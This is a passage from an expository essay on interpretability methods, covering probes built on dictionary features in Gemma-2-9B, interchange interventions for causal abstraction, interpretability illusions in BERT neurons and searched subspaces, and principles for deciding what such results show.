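Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether dictionaries help with a practical task: answering yes-or-no questions about texts from a model's activations. They collected 113 questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an address was in Manhattan, and trained probes to answer them from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. Some probes used up to 128 dictionary features, chosen because their average activity differed most between the yes and no examples. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations.

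They expected dictionaries to help most under difficult conditions, so they tested four: very few training examples, many more examples of one answer than the other, wrong labels in the training data, and test texts unlike the training texts. Dictionaries gave no overall advantage in any of them. In a direct comparison, the dictionary probes did best on 2.2 per cent of the datasets.

Anthropic had earlier reported a more favourable result after combining each feature's activity across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the dictionary probes won 19.6 per cent of the time. This fell to 8.7 per cent when they let the competitors combine information across tokens too, using a better method.

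These experiments are evidence against using dictionaries to detect concepts that people can already name. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should instead use them to discover unknown concepts. Dictionaries would have to do this to replace an experimenter's prior knowledge, and an experiment in which someone supplies the question and the labelled answers can't test whether they do.

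One of Kantamneni and colleagues' results comes closer. In a standard collection of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, a single feature repeatedly failed to match the labels, and in many of these cases the labels seemed to be wrong. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and by majority vote the models found a quarter of the labels wrong. A simple probe revealed the same errors, but the researchers noticed them first through the feature.

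### Testing a variable that somebody proposes

The alternative is to start with a guess, as in causal abstraction. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, names its intermediate variables, and says which part of the network holds each one. Under the formal requirement set out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), a map must translate the network's states into the algorithm's states, and changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same result as making the corresponding change in the network.

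The usual test is an interchange intervention. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and we think it first computes the sum of the first two. We run it on a base problem, 2 + 3 + 4, and a source problem, 5 + 1 + 7. We then run the base problem again, but replace the activations we think hold the intermediate sum with those from the source. If those activations do hold the sum, the model should answer 6 + 4 = 10 instead of 9.

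| What the copied activations carry | Answer |
|---|---|
| the sum of the first two numbers | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| the first number only | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| the final total | 13 |
| nothing that the model uses | 9 |

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of problems and report how often the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Unlike a probe, the test can succeed only if the model uses what the researchers copied.

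If the proposed variable is wrong, the test will usually fail. We can't tell from the failure alone whether the model uses a different variable, or whether the proposed one is right but is in another layer or spread across units we didn't change. The other answers in the table give some clues, but only because we listed those possibilities beforehand.

A wrong variable can also pass the test if the problems are too similar. Suppose the second number is always 3, and the source problem is 5 + 3 + 7. Copying the sum of the first two numbers gives 8 + 4 = 12, and copying only the first number gives 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. We cannot distinguish the two hypotheses with problems of this kind, however many we try. Ewert had the same difficulty with his toads, because every class of cell matched the animals' behaviour until he added the antiworms.

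### Interventions that mislead

A variable doesn't have to occupy whole units, so researchers often use a program to search for the direction, or set of directions, that makes the swaps succeed. The search can find directions that work for the wrong reason, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an interpretability illusion.

A network with three units is enough to produce one. Units 1 and 3 both copy the input, but the output ignores unit 1. Unit 2 is always zero, although the output would respond if it changed. The rule is

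output = unit 3 + 2 × unit 2.

An input of 3 gives the activations (3, 0, 3) and the output 3, and an input of 7 gives (7, 0, 7) and the output 7. If we replace the part of the first run's activations that lies along the diagonal between units 1 and 2 with the same part from the second run, the activations become (5, 2, 3) and the output becomes 3 + 4 = 7. This matches the second run's output, but only because the swap switched on unit 2, which is never active in normal operation. The swap makes the diagonal seem to carry the input, even though the output normally comes entirely from unit 3.

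Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search methods in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the original definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how the critics trained and evaluated the method, though they acknowledge that the examples have helped the field. At least in the three-unit case, an experimenter could catch the error by checking whether the swap puts the network into a state it never reaches on its own.

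A deeper problem with letting a program search for the match is that a flexible enough search can find one even in a model that cannot do the task. The program learns an alignment map, which *Parasite Features* (2026) describes as a one-to-one function that exposes variables hidden in the activations. A rotation is a simple alignment map. A sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table, relabelling the activations so that every swap leads back to some activation with the desired answer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. It reports perfect scores even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

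A successful swap is informative only if the map is simple, and the researcher has to decide in advance what counts as simple. Most researchers assume that variables correspond to directions in the model's activations. Dictionary learning also relies on this assumption.

### One neuron, three subjects

Using too narrow a set of texts can mislead researchers even without any intervention. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They picked neurons from its last layer and looked at the ten sentences that activated each one most.

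In a set of 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the sentences that most activated it began with dates and described events such as the Battle of Britain. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have named the neuron with some confidence, but each collection would have led to a different name.

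To find out how common this was, two people looked at each group of ten sentences without knowing how it had been chosen. Both found a pattern for 80 per cent of the 25 neurons tested, but for only 14 per cent of groups picked at random. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

Random directions in the activation space did as well as neurons, at 82 per cent, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences did not show that the neuron was special. This is partly because BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences furthest along any direction are probably close together and have a good deal in common. BERT also keeps the four collections in largely separate regions, so the pattern can differ from one collection to the next. Finding a pattern in the top sentences therefore does not show that the direction measures that pattern.

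Dictionary features in newer models have a similar problem. Kantamneni and colleagues examined one in Gemma-2-9B that was described as "mentions of living rooms" but tracked the English phrase more than the concept. On English text it identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On French translations its score was 0.64. When they had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

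Another feature seemed to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people, with a score of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with one. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes the same risk when researchers replace a network with a simpler approximation. An approximation that matches the network on familiar inputs can still mislead researchers about how the network will behave on others.

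Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections of text. The living-room feature supports this advice, since researchers found the error in its interpretation as soon as they tried French. But they had to think of trying French, because broader data exposes a mistake only if it varies the property that the original texts held constant. Similarly, photographs revealed effects in visual cortex that did not appear with gratings. In language, there is no obvious limit to the number of properties that might matter.

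### What the evidence entitles anyone to claim

Some of the disagreement is about what to infer from results more than about technique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the field needs philosophers' help, and Hu and colleagues offer principles for deciding what each kind of result supports. They separate claims that are easily confused. Information may be present in a model's activations without the model using it. A part may affect the answer without doing the job that researchers have assigned to it. Researchers may also know what several parts do without knowing how those parts depend on one another.

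Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to work out what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

Interventions deal with that problem but can misstate how much a part contributes. When experimenters temporarily silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird immediately sings badly, but if they destroy the region, the bird soon recovers. The silencing also disturbs areas downstream, so its immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. Removing an attention head from a language model can instead understate the head's importance, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate, by an amount that varies with the text.

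Hu and colleagues also advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Neurons, features, groups of directions and circuits are all candidates, and an explanation that fails at one level may hold at another. Their example is a set of unstable features that fill a stable part of activation space. This is a sensible way to read the dictionary results, but researchers still have to identify the variable that this part of the space represents.

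To get from showing that a part matters to showing what it does, they suggest stating the operation precisely, then working out from that where and when a disturbance should have effects and what it should leave unchanged. The @@ test in the line-break study is an example.
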